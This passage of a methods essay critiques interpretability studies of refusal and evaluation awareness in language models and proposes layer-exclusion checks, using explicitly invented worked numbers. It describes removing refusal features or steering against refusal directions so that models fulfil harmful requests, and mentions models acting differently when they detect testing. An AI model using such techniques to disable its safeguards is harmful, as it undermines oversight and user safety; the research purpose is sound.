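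Feng and colleagues also measured awareness that the model did not express. They built a probe from prompts with the answers "Testing" and "Deployment" and chose layer 63 of the 64-layer model, where the probe worked best. Its AUC there was 0.814, but they measured this on the same 120 prompts they used to choose the layer. A probe so close to the output may respond to words the model is about to write. Before the reasoning began, fixing 30,000 selected neurons lowered the probe's score by 1.98, and fixing matched random neurons lowered it by 1.07. More than half of the drop may therefore be a general effect of fixing so many neurons.

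### How to test the two accounts

Several experiments could distinguish an effect that passes through awareness from a direct effect on refusal:

| Experiment | Prediction if awareness causes the change | Prediction if the vector acts directly on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the refusal component from the vector, then steer | Refusals still change | Refusals stay the same |
| Steer, but hold later awareness signals at their normal values | Refusals stay the same | Refusals still change |
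| Steer against awareness on prompts that the model takes for real use | Refusals hardly change | Refusals still fall |
| Make a test look like real use, without steering | Refusals fall | Refusals need not change |

When researchers remove the refusal component, they should remove it only from the vector they add. Erasing refusal from every later layer as well would block the path by which real awareness could lead to refusal. An ablation should likewise leave later layers able to respond, as Feng and colleagues' protected version does.

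Holding later signals fixed is harder, because the researcher needs a reliable measure of awareness at every layer. Gurnee and colleagues did this for a simpler behaviour, naming a concept. They first swapped the part of a concept that their lens could not read, and the new concept entered the model's top five answers in only 5% of trials. They then repeated the swap while holding the concept's lens readings at their normal values at every layer and position. The effect fell to zero, so it had passed through the part that the lens can read. A similar experiment on awareness would measure refusals instead of the named concept.

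Changing the prompt avoids relying on any internal vector, but the new prompt must make the same harmful request. If it also makes the request sound more serious, refusals may change for that reason. The strongest evidence would be that changing the test cues alters refusals, and that this effect disappears when the researcher holds evaluation awareness fixed.

### A gate in the final layer

Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, propose that MLPs in late layers produce a signal about harmfulness, and that a sparse set of neurons in the final layer acts as a gate, using this signal to allow or refuse an answer.

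They studied six models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Each harmful prompt had a harmless partner that differed in a few words, such as "book" for "bomb". They ran the harmful prompt, replaced part of the model's activations with those from the harmless run, and recorded the probabilities for the next token. If $P_{hf}$ and $P_{hl}$ are the probabilities from the unaltered harmful and harmless runs and $P^*$ those after the replacement, the indirect effect is

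$$IE = \lVert P_{hf} - P_{hl} \rVert - \lVert P^* - P_{hl} \rVert,$$

where the double bars mean the sum of absolute differences over the vocabulary. A positive value means that the replacement moved the output towards that of the harmless run.

The researchers swept through all the layers, replacing whole layers, attention outputs, MLP outputs and small groups of neurons one at a time, and compared each result with the two unaltered runs. No run replaced everything except one layer. Late layers had positive effects, while the final layer had a negative effect in every model. The researchers interpret the negative effect as a sign of the gate because, in their view, forcing the final layer towards compliance disrupts the output once earlier layers have signalled a refusal.

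The whole-layer results do not fit the intervention as Ganguli and Moraffah describe it. Fully replacing the state at any layer should reproduce the harmless output, so the effect should be positive and equally large at every layer, but they report values near zero in the middle layers and below zero at the end. Differences in prompt length could cause some of the mismatch. Another possible cause at the final layer is that standard software returns an already normalised state, which would be normalised again when put back.

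The MLP results do not have this problem, because an MLP's output is only part of the stream. But a negative effect can arise there without any gate. Take the vocabulary of "Sorry" as $(1, 0)$ and "Sure" as $(0, 1)$, ignore the normalisation, and suppose that the last MLP only tones down whichever word is ahead:

| Run | Stream before the last MLP | Last MLP adds | Final vector | Probability of "Sorry" |
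|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | $(4, 1)$ | $(-1, 0)$ | $(3, 1)$ | 88% |
| Harmless prompt | $(1, 4)$ | $(0, -1)$ | $(1, 3)$ | 12% |
| Harmful prompt with the harmless MLP output | $(4, 1)$ | $(0, -1)$ | $(4, 0)$ | 98% |

The replacement removes the correction to "Sorry" and lowers "Sure" instead. The output moves further from the harmless run, and the indirect effect is $1.52 - 1.73 \approx -0.20$. The last MLP in this example computes nothing specific to harm. The example is plausible because Lad and colleagues found that neurons that lower token scores are common in the last few layers.

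The evidence that the gate is sparse is even weaker. Replacing small groups of neurons had effects of around $10^{-4}$, with no significant peak in most models, while replacing larger components had clear effects. Ganguli and Moraffah take this as a sign that few neurons are responsible, but it more naturally suggests that many neurons each contribute a little. Showing sparsity would require finding a small set of neurons that reproduces most of the larger component's effect.

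The detailed account of the gate comes from one pair of prompts, about making a bomb and making a book, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The most likely next token for the bomb prompt was "calor". It became "shelter" after the replacements at layers 22 and 24, and "shell" after the one at the final layer. None of these words clearly begins a refusal or a set of instructions, so a change between them is weak evidence of whether the model would have complied.

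### Telling a late decision from a handle on words

If some final-layer neurons have a large effect on refusals, they might combine evidence about the request to make a late decision about whether to answer. Alternatively, they might only affect output words directly, so that changing them raises or lowers the probability of "Sorry" regardless of how the model has assessed the request. Next-token probabilities after a replacement cannot distinguish these possibilities, because they would change in either case.

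Prompts that separate refusing from its usual wording would help distinguish neurons that control whether a model refuses from neurons that control which words it uses. A model can refuse with "I can't", with "That would be dangerous" or in another language, and it can open with "I'm sorry" when a user has asked for a letter of apology. Neurons that control refusal should behave similarly in all the refusals and differently in the letter, while the behaviour of neurons that control wording should depend on the opening word.

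A researcher could also fix the first word and judge the complete answer. If forcing the answer to start with "Sure" changes as many refusals as replacing the neurons does, the neurons may affect only the first word. If replacing them still changes the answer when the first word is fixed, they affect more than that word.

If the final neurons act as the proposed gate, the signal from earlier layers also has to pass through them. A researcher could test this by putting activations from the harmless run into the late layers while holding the final neurons at their values from the harmful run. Most of the effect on the output should then disappear. If the output changes almost as much as it does when the neurons are free to change, the earlier layers mostly affect it directly through the residual stream.

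Before the last layer, researchers can check whether later computation uses a value or merely passes it to the output. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the sum $(4 + 17) \times 2 + 7$, whose intermediate results are 21 and 42. Swapping the lens direction for 42 with the one for 63 made 70 much more likely, since $63 + 7 = 70$. Swapping 21 for 63 instead made 133 more likely, since $63 \times 2 + 7 = 133$. If the directions had only promoted words, both swaps would have made "63" more likely. No direction can pass this test at the final layer because no computation remains, so a claim about a decision there needs evidence about what sets the neurons' values.

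### A group of 800 features in Gemma

In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested whether sparse autoencoder features offer precise control over refusal. In their main experiments on Gemma-2-9B-it, they ranked the features at layer 20 by how closely they aligned with that layer's refusal direction, then ablated the highest-ranked ones on prompts the model normally refused. They counted an answer as a success only if one automatic judge rated it unsafe and a separate check found it coherent. As a further check, a second judge assessed whether the answer fulfilled the harmful request.

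Ablating a single feature had almost no effect. Ablating the best one succeeded on at most 4% of prompts, and the average was below 0.2%. Ablating the top 800 together raised the rate to about 17%, while ablating 1,600 random features as a control gave 1.5%. With the top 3,200 ablated, only 31% of answers were coherent. A human reader checked a sample of 30 incoherent answers that had been rated unsafe and found that all of them were meaningless.

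Luo and colleagues reasonably conclude that control over refusal is spread over the group, but the single-feature results do not show that the features compensate for each other. If 800 features contributed equally and independently to a 17% effect, each would contribute about 0.02 percentage points. The single-feature test used 480 prompts, so one changed answer shifts the result by about 0.2 points, ten times as much. Features with small, additive effects would therefore give the same results in this test as redundant features.

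The group isn't independent evidence of a mechanism either, because the refusal direction determined which features went into it. Together, the 800 feature directions can express 75% of the refusal direction's length, compared with about 47% for 800 random directions in Gemma's 3,584-dimensional stream.

The layer scan repeated the 800-feature ablation at five layers of the 42-layer model, one at a time. The success rates were 7.5% at layer 10, 17.5% at layer 15, 17% at layer 20, 27.5% at layer 25 and 29% at layer 30. Scores on general knowledge and arithmetic stayed close to normal at every layer. The ablation at layer 10 changed the activations most but had the smallest effect, so larger disturbances do not explain the pattern. All five layers lie well before the output, which rules out a pure last-layer effect. But the scan does not show whether any layer is necessary.

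The comparison between methods also depended on the layers used. Luo and colleagues matched the total size of the change to the activations, but they first applied steering against the refusal direction at all layers and the features at only one. The features looked more efficient in that comparison, but steering looked more efficient when applied at layer 20 alone.

| Relative change to activations | Features compared with steering at all layers | Features compared with steering at layer 20 only |
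|---|---|---|
| About 0.15 | +9.4 points | −3.4 points |
| About 0.20 | +10.4 points | −5.8 points |
| About 0.30 | +6.6 points | −28.6 points |

The table gives the success rate of feature ablation minus that of steering. The apparent advantage came from concentrating the change at one layer, not from using sparse features. Luo and colleagues found larger advantages in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-27B-it, but they compared feature ablation only with steering at all layers in those models, so those results may have the same explanation. In a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with 1,600 features ablated, the success rate was 47.7% according to one judge and 0.8% according to the other.

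Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) found in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* that a set of features can be useful for controlling a behaviour even if the behaviour can also arise in other ways.

### Mediation fractions for personal data

A mediation fraction is the share of an effect that passes through a feature, which is more informative than a report that ablating the feature had some effect. In *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026; not the LayerMix team) calculated such fractions for features that might lead a model to reveal personal data. They fine-tuned three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on invented medical notes containing names, patient numbers, phone numbers and email addresses. They then trained sparse autoencoders at about 25%, 50% and 75% of each model's depth, which they had chosen in advance and which are not close to the output.

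They first used the usual method of choosing the feature whose suppression most reduces the log-probability of the personal data. By that measure, 17 of the 36 combinations of model, layer and type of data appeared successful. Only one still passed when they also required the data to fall in the model's ranking of likely tokens, and both effects to be at least five times those of random directions of the same size.

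That one case was names at the middle layer of Llama. Suppressing the chosen feature lowered the log-probability by 1.06, while suppressing 20 other directions from the same autoencoder lowered it by 0.007 on average. A quarter of the way through the model, the chosen feature for names had a much larger effect, 4.57, but 14 of 20 other directions had a larger effect still. Choosing the layer by effect size in a layer sweep would have led to this earlier layer, where the effect was not specific to the feature.

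For the mediation study, they chose candidates differently, by how often a feature was active just before the personal data. Let $T$ be the model's average preference for the original data over a made-up replacement, measured in log-probability, and let $R_f$ be the preference that remains after ablating feature $f$. The mediation fraction is

$$MF_f = 1 - \frac{R_f}{T}.$$

In Gemma, $T$ for email addresses was 2.58 and $R_f$ averaged 2.50 over the candidate features, so a typical candidate mediated about 3% of the preference. For names, the values were 0.609 and 0.408, so a typical candidate mediated 33%. Removing random directions slightly strengthened the preference for names, which corresponds to about −7%.

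Lee and colleagues report that 146 of 150 candidate features were indistinguishable from random directions, meaning that the ratio of $R_f$ to the corresponding value for a random direction was between 0.5 and 2. Both values measure the preference that *remains*, so if a random direction removes nothing, a feature that mediates 40% of the preference has a ratio of 0.6 and counts as indistinguishable. The result therefore shows that very few single features mediate more than half of the preference. The 146 features may still have specific effects, and the average of 33% for names suggests that some do.

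The fraction can also be too high. Lee and colleagues ablated the feature only in the run with the original data, not in the run with the replacement. A feature whose ablation made all names harder to predict would therefore count as a mediator of the memorised name. Ablating it in both runs would correct for this.

Each average covers 15 features, five from each of the three layers. Four of the 15 candidate features for names in Gemma passed the criterion, and all four could belong to the same layer. Recalculating the average three times, leaving out a different layer each time, would show whether the 33% depends on a single layer.

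## Which layer checks a mediation claim should report

A mediated share, such as the 33% that Lee and colleagues calculated for names in Gemma, combines effects at several layers into one number. Nine checks would show which layers that number depends on. Researchers have published most of these checks in some setting, but they rarely run them together.

Suppose researchers claim that a direction $\hat r$ in a 32-layer chat model mediates refusal (all the numbers in this example are invented). They have 250 pairs of prompts, each made up of a harmful request and a harmless partner that differs in a few words. The intact model refuses 225 of the harmful requests and 25 of the harmless ones, a gap of 200. The researchers then fix the component along $\hat r$ at its harmless average, $m_l$, at every layer $l$ in a chosen set:

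$$x' = x + (m_l - \hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r.$$

As with Lee and colleagues' mediation fraction, the mediated share is the part of the gap that the intervention removes.

With the direction fixed at all 32 layers, the model refuses 133 harmful requests and 25 harmless ones. The gap falls to 108, so the share is $1 - 108/200 = 0.46$. The model refuses 25 harmless requests in every other run too.

| Layers where the direction is fixed | Harmful requests refused | Mediated share |
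|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 133 | 0.46 |
| All but one of layers 1 to 31 | 131 to 143 | 0.41 to 0.47 |
| All but layer 32 | 207 | 0.09 |
| All but layers 31 and 32 | 209 | 0.08 |
| All but layers 30 to 32 | 213 | 0.06 |
| Layer 32 only | 151 | 0.37 |
| One of layers 1 to 31 only | 213 to 225 | 0.00 to 0.06 |

The next table lists the checks. Those marked as inferences follow from the arithmetic of the residual stream and have no known direct precedent.

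| Check | Error it catches | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the layer range and outcome in advance | Choosing whichever layers or measure look best | Published precedent |
| Publish the full layer sweep | Reporting a peak without the layers that contradict it | Published precedent |
| Leave out each layer | Crediting many layers with one layer's effect | Precedent for pooled scores; rare for interventions |
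| Leave out the last one, two and three layers | Mistaking control over words for an earlier representation | Precedent for a single cutoff; comparing several is an inference |
| Leave out adjacent blocks | Missing layers that mask each other | Precedent for deleting or transplanting layers; an inference for mediation |
| Intervene at one layer only | Confusing a layer's own effect with the effect of the rest | Published precedent |
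| Compare with random directions of equal size | Mistaking general damage for a specific effect | Published precedent |
| Refit the direction after the intervention | Assuming that the information has gone | Published precedent |
| Judge whole responses as well as the first token | Mistaking a new opening for a new decision | Published precedent |

### Decisions to make before the first run

Researchers should write down the layer range, the prompts, the method for finding the direction and the outcome measure before they see any results. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) did this in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, a study of why models abandon correct answers when a user objects. They published their hypotheses, thresholds and order of work before collecting data. One prediction was that, in models of every size, objections would turn more correct answers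 wrong than wrong answers correct. Readers can see that this prediction failed because it was on record.

The reason for choosing a layer range should not depend on the result. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers dropped the early layers of Qwen3-4B because steering there often produced degenerate text. That reason is sensible, but they saw the problem only after intervening. A rule stated in advance, such as dropping any layer where more than 10% of responses are incoherent, would leave less discretion over which layers to drop.

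Testing a narrow range of layers can also limit the conclusion. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral reasoning, steered a 28-layer Qwen model with one direction at each of layers 6 to 15 in turn. It chose these layers because the two kinds of reasoning separated best at layer 10. Steering had a significant effect at all ten layers, and the paper concluded that the effect belongs to a ten-layer processing region. However, a vector added at layer 6 is still in the residual stream at layer 15, so all ten results could come from one later layer that uses it.

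The method for finding the direction also affects the result. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributed between 58% and 96% of gender bias to layer 31, depending on how the researchers extracted the direction. The choice of outcome mattered even more. When they measured a two-way probability, every layer appeared to have the same effect because the probabilities had saturated.

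Researchers should choose the prompts from the intact run and keep the same set throughout. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, edited steps in models' written reasoning and checked whether the answers changed accordingly. Counting only the problems that GLM-5.3 had first answered correctly raised the rate by 7.4 percentage points. If $A$ records whether the answer changed accordingly and $C$ whether the first answer was correct, the shift is exactly

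$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(A, C)}{P(C = 1)}.$$

A layer check can have the same problem less obviously. Aamir and Bin Adil kept only the questions that a model answered correctly both with and without the ablation. This is reasonable for one comparison, but with 32 exclusions it would select up to 32 different sets of questions, so the layers' influences would no longer be comparable.

### Running the exclusions

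Before the sweep, researchers should check that the code has no effect when it should have none. Robbani copied a run's own activations back into it, which must leave the output unchanged. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) patched three models but had to discard the results for one. That model's software stored its layers under a different name, and the result was a profile that no valid patch could produce.

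All runs also need the same software and numerical precision. Aamir and Bin Adil found that reduced precision alone changed about 10% of outcome labels. In the invented study, the largest change from leaving out an earlier layer is a net 10 of 250 responses, or 4%. A difference in precision between runs could easily hide a change of that size or produce one.

The full sweep should include the variation at each layer as well as the average. For two of the six kinds of demographic group that Robbani tested, the layer with the largest average shift failed a test that another layer passed with a smaller, steadier shift. Neither layer passed the stricter main test, but a reader who saw only the largest average would miss the layer with the steadier shift.

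In the example, leaving out any one earlier layer gives a share between 0.41 and 0.47. This consistency is weak evidence of robustness because it follows from the arithmetic for almost any direction fixed throughout the stream. Researchers should therefore say whether they intervened on the stream or on each layer's output.

The result without layer 32 is more informative. Fixing the direction at layers 1 to 31 gives a share of only 0.09, even though it removes whatever those layers wrote along the direction, including content that would otherwise have reached the output directly. Fixing it at layer 32 alone gives 0.37, so layer 32 itself probably writes most of the content that matters there.

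The last layer may be where the model decides to refuse. Layer 32 could combine evidence that lies along other directions and write the result along $\hat r$. The result of excluding layer 32 counts against the claim that $\hat r$ carries the decision at earlier layers, but it doesn't rule out a late decision. Distinguishing a late decision from control over words would require the same tests as the proposed gate in the final layer.

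Leaving out the last two layers, and then the last three, tests whether the problem extends further back. If the share had stayed at 0.40 without layer 32 but dropped to 0.05 without layers 30 to 32, leaving out only layer 32 would have missed the problem. Three layers is a reasonable limit for a model of this size, because the range where Claude Sonnet 4.5's readings turned to the next token covered about 8% of its depth, which corresponds to 2.6 layers in a 32-layer model. Deeper models need more layers left out.

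For the block check, the researchers leave out layers 1 to 4, then 5 to 8, and so on. Suppose the share is between 0.38 and 0.47 when any of the first seven blocks is left out, and 0.05 when the last one is. These results would add nothing to the earlier ones. In another model, a block might matter even though none of its layers did individually. The check could still miss a group of layers that straddles two blocks. A second grid shifted by two layers would detect such a group, but would require seven more runs.

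The single-layer runs show how the last layer combines with the others. In this case the two effects add up to the total, since $0.09 + 0.37 = 0.46$. If each had been 0.40, either part would have been nearly sufficient alone, as in an OR gate, and if each had been 0.05, the effect would have needed both. A matching total can be a coincidence, so the researchers should also check whether the two interventions change the same responses. Shares also need not be fractions of a whole. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* reports a share of 107% for one layer.

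### Checking what the intervention did

Because the stream may hardly vary along a random direction, a fair control makes a change of the same size along a random unit vector $\hat u$:

$$x' = x + (m_l - \hat r \cdot x)\,\hat u.$$

Matching sizes at each layer has precedent. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) scaled its steering vectors to 3% of the residual stream's average norm at each layer. It also estimated separately how much steering changed a model's confidence and how much it changed the rule for declining to answer based on that confidence.

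A good control visibly changes the text. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed one fitted direction at all 80 layers of a model and compared the result with an intact run and with the removal of a random direction. Removing the random direction altered 42 of 50 completions in one half of the data and 44 of 50 in the other, but preserved the behaviour. Because the control changed the text without changing the behaviour, the effect on behaviour was specific to the fitted direction.

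Suppose that in the invented study, 20 random directions give shares between −0.02 and 0.03, whether the researchers apply them at all layers, all but the last, or only the last. Both 0.09 and 0.37 are then larger than any share from a random direction. With 20 random directions, the smallest possible p-value is $1/21$, or about 0.048.

At the last layer, a random direction is a weak control because it rarely favours refusal words. A stricter control is the difference between the unembedding rows for "Sorry" and "Sure". If fixing that direction also gives a share of about 0.37, there is little reason to think that $\hat r$ represents anything beyond the choice of words. This control is inferred from how the last layer works.

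After the intervention, the researchers refit the direction at each layer, as Jiang did with probes, and report whether the new direction still separates harmful from harmless requests.

Papers that make a mediation claim should also compare results measured on the first token with results measured on the whole response. Suppose that the intervention at all layers stops 142 responses from opening with a refusal word, but a judge who reads complete answers finds only 92 fewer refusals. The share would be 0.71 by the first measure and 0.46 by the second, because about 50 responses still refuse but open with different words. Judging whole responses also introduces errors. Aamir and Bin Adil used a language model as a judge, and it agreed with one of them on 81% of 200 answers. They also found that counting withdrawn answers together with wrong ones could reverse the sign of a comparison.

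### An interval for each exclusion

The uncertainty in this example comes from the choice of prompts. The researchers should resample prompts rather than layers, because the layers are not a sample. In *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, Krishnamachari (2026) warns against pseudoreplication, or treating dependent observations as independent.

To bootstrap an interval for each layer's influence, the researchers draw 250 prompt pairs at random with replacement, keeping each pair's results from every run together. They recalculate all the shares and record each layer's influence $\Delta_l$ (the full share minus the share without layer $l$). They repeat this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of a layer's recorded values is its interval. If several prompts are paraphrases of one request, they resample requests instead of prompt pairs. Aamir and Bin Adil resampled questions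 in this way because each question appeared in several conversations.

Keeping the runs paired makes the intervals much narrower. Suppose that leaving out a layer turns $b$ responses into refusals and $c$ refusals into answers. If the original gap of 200 is treated as fixed, the standard error of $\Delta_l$ is approximately

$$s_l = \frac{1}{200}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{250}}.$$

| Layer left out | $b$ | $c$ | Influence | 95% interval | Interval corrected for 32 layers |
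|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 78 | 4 | 0.37 | 0.29 to 0.45 | 0.25 to 0.49 |
| 14 | 16 | 6 | 0.05 | 0.004 to 0.096 | −0.02 to 0.12 |

Had the researchers treated the two runs as independent samples, the interval for layer 14 would have been more than twice as wide.

An interval for the difference also prevents the common mistake of inferring that two effects differ because one interval excludes zero and the other includes it. Aamir and Bin Adil ablated a direction that had passed their validation test in Qwen2.5-7B, and the model reversed 4.8 points fewer of its correct answers (interval 1.2 to 8.3). Ablating a direction that had failed the test in the 1.5-billion-parameter model reduced reversals by 2.1 points, with an interval that included zero. They concluded that the first direction matters and the second does not. But the difference is 2.7 points, with an interval of roughly −2.6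 to 8.0 if the errors are independent, so these results do not establish a contrast. Their comparison with Llama-3.1-8B, where reversals rose by 1.4 points, is better supported.

A second objection to the procedure is that running so many checks gives researchers many chances to pick a result. This is a real risk when they search for a layer that matters. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), an uncorrected search through the layers of an untrained, randomly initialised network found "significant" correlations with the sentiment of film reviews. An uncorrected search would also pick out layer 14 in the example, because its ordinary interval just excludes zero. The interval includes zero once it is corrected for the 32 layers searched.

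The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of layers. The table uses it, so each corrected interval extends 3.16 standard errors either side instead of 1.96. Because neighbouring layers give similar results, this is stricter than necessary. A less wasteful method finds the largest standardised error across all layers in each bootstrap sample,

$$M = \max_l \frac{|\Delta_l^{*} - \Delta_l|}{s_l},$$

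where $\Delta_l^{*}$ is the influence in that sample, and uses the 95th percentile of $M$ in place of 3.16. Robbani and Aamir and Bin Adil used permutation tests built on the same idea. Researchers who want to list several layers can control the expected proportion of false discoveries instead, as in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*.

The objection is weaker against a claim of stability, which has to survive every exclusion, because each extra check gives the claim another chance to fail. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a study of language benchmarks, left out each of 17 model families in turn and called an association robust only if it remained significant every time. It treated this as a stability criterion and did not correct for the 17 tests. Two other associations lost significance when particular families were left out.

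A non-significant change is not evidence of stability, since in a small study no exclusion would produce a significant change. The researchers should set a margin in advance, say 0.10, and call the share stable only if the interval for every exclusion lies between −0.10 and 0.10. Layer 32 fails, while layer 14 narrowly passes on its ordinary interval, which is appropriate here because every layer must pass.

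### Wording that the results justify

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes which claims about refusal different kinds of evidence support. A probe can show that refusal is decodable from a layer, and an intervention can show that a change at that layer alters refusal under the tested conditions. Neither justifies calling the result *the* refusal mechanism. Layer exclusions make the intervention claim more precise, but they don't justify that stronger claim either.

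The wording below is an inference from that distinction and from the arithmetic of the residual stream.

| Result pattern | Justified wording | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Stable under all exclusions | "Fixing this direction changes refusals on these prompts, and the effect does not depend on any one layer, on any tested block or on the last three layers." | "Several layers independently cause refusal." |
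| Dependent on the last layer | "Most of the measured effect arises at the last layer's output. A small share remains without it." | "The model's recognition of danger mediates refusal." |
| Dependent on one middle layer | "The effect depends on intervening at layer 14, which suggests that later layers use the signal present there." | "Layer 14 decides whether to refuse." |
| Dependent only on blocks | "The effect depends on intervening somewhere in layers 13 to 16, but not on any one of them." | "Each of these layers is sufficient for refusal." |

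The invented study falls in the second row. The researchers could write: "Fixing the direction at all layers closed 46% of the gap in refusals. Leaving out the last layer reduced this to 9%, so most of the effect arises at the model's output." They should also give an interval for the 9%. If fixing the direction at layers 1 to 31 turned 24 refusals into answers and 6 answers into refusals, the interval would be 4% to 14%, which would support a small effect before the last layer.

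It helps to decide in advance what weaker claim to make if the stronger one fails. Under the protocol in *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), an average counts as stable only if it keeps its direction when any one model or task family is left out and no interval supports a material effect in the opposite direction. If the estimates cross zero but stay small, the researchers will describe an average effect that varies between groups. A layer study could adopt the same rule.

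Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, make a similar request of anyone making a causal claim about a model's internals: list the assumptions, stress-test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed. None of the ten interpretability papers they examined had a section on such assumptions, and only three tested sensitivity even partially. They chose the papers deliberately, so the counts do not estimate how common the problem is. For a mediation claim, excluding layers serves as the stress test, and the table shows how the conclusion changes.

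### The number of runs, and a cheaper minimum

A third objection is that full sweeps cost too much on large models. For a 32-layer model, the procedure requires:

| Runs on the full prompt set | Number |
|---|---|
| Intact model, and intervention at all layers | 2 |
| Leaving out each layer | 32 |
| Leaving out the last two and the last three | 2 |
| Leaving out blocks of four | 8 |
| Intervening at one layer only | 32 |
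| 20 random directions at all layers, all but the last, and the last alone | 60 |
| Total | 136 |

Running 250 prompt pairs through 136 runs produces 68,000 responses. Refitting the direction adds 32 small fits but no new responses. If the claim names another layer, the researchers also need 20 random directions at that layer.

Much of this work can stop at the first token. *PatchLens* (2026) explains that a patching test takes three forward passes, one for each of the two prompts and one for the patched run. The first two can be reused for every layer, so a sweep of 32 layers takes 34 passes per prompt pair instead of 96. Robbani put 33 copies of each prompt in one batch, one for each layer and one for a control, and completed the sweep in a single pass. Batching saves time but doesn't reduce the amount of computation.

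Storing intermediate states saves computation. When the researchers leave out layer 20, the first 19 layers behave exactly as they did in the full intervention, so only the layers after 20 need to run again. Running all 32 exclusions this way takes 496 layer applications per prompt instead of 1,024. The saving ends once the model starts writing different answers.

A check may also need fewer prompts than standard formulas suggest. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives a simple bound for scores between 0 and 1. Under this bound, estimating one average to within 0.05 takes 738 samples, and estimating 32 at once takes 1,431. Methods that adapt to the observed variance needed 10 to 30 times fewer samples in the paper's experiments. To confirm that 13 attention heads in GPT-2 restored at least 90% of a behaviour, the adaptive method needed 102 samples and the simple bound 1,875.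 Unlike ordinary intervals, the adaptive method's confidence intervals also remain valid if researchers check the results as they arrive and stop early.

Testing fewer layers is riskier because it can miss an effect confined to a single layer, even when the average effect barely changes. In *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, sampling every eighth layer gave an average effect within 2.1% of the average from twice as many layers. In the invented study, however, sampling layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 would have missed the only layer that mattered.

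The cost is hardest to avoid when each run is a long agentic task. The blackmail test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used 180 runs per condition, so 136 conditions would take 24,480. A minimum set of seven is more realistic:

- the intact model
- the intervention at all layers
- the intervention at all but the last layer
- the intervention at all but the last three layers
- the intervention at the last layer only
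- one random direction of equal size at all but the last layer
- one random direction of equal size at the last layer only

This would take 1,260 runs for the blackmail test and 3,500 responses for the invented study, about 5% of the full procedure. Judging from the arithmetic, these seven should give the most informative results. They can show whether an effect depends on the last few layers, but not whether it depends on a middle layer or block, and one random direction gives only a rough control. If the effect persists without the last three layers, researchers can report that, but they can't claim it is stable under all exclusions.
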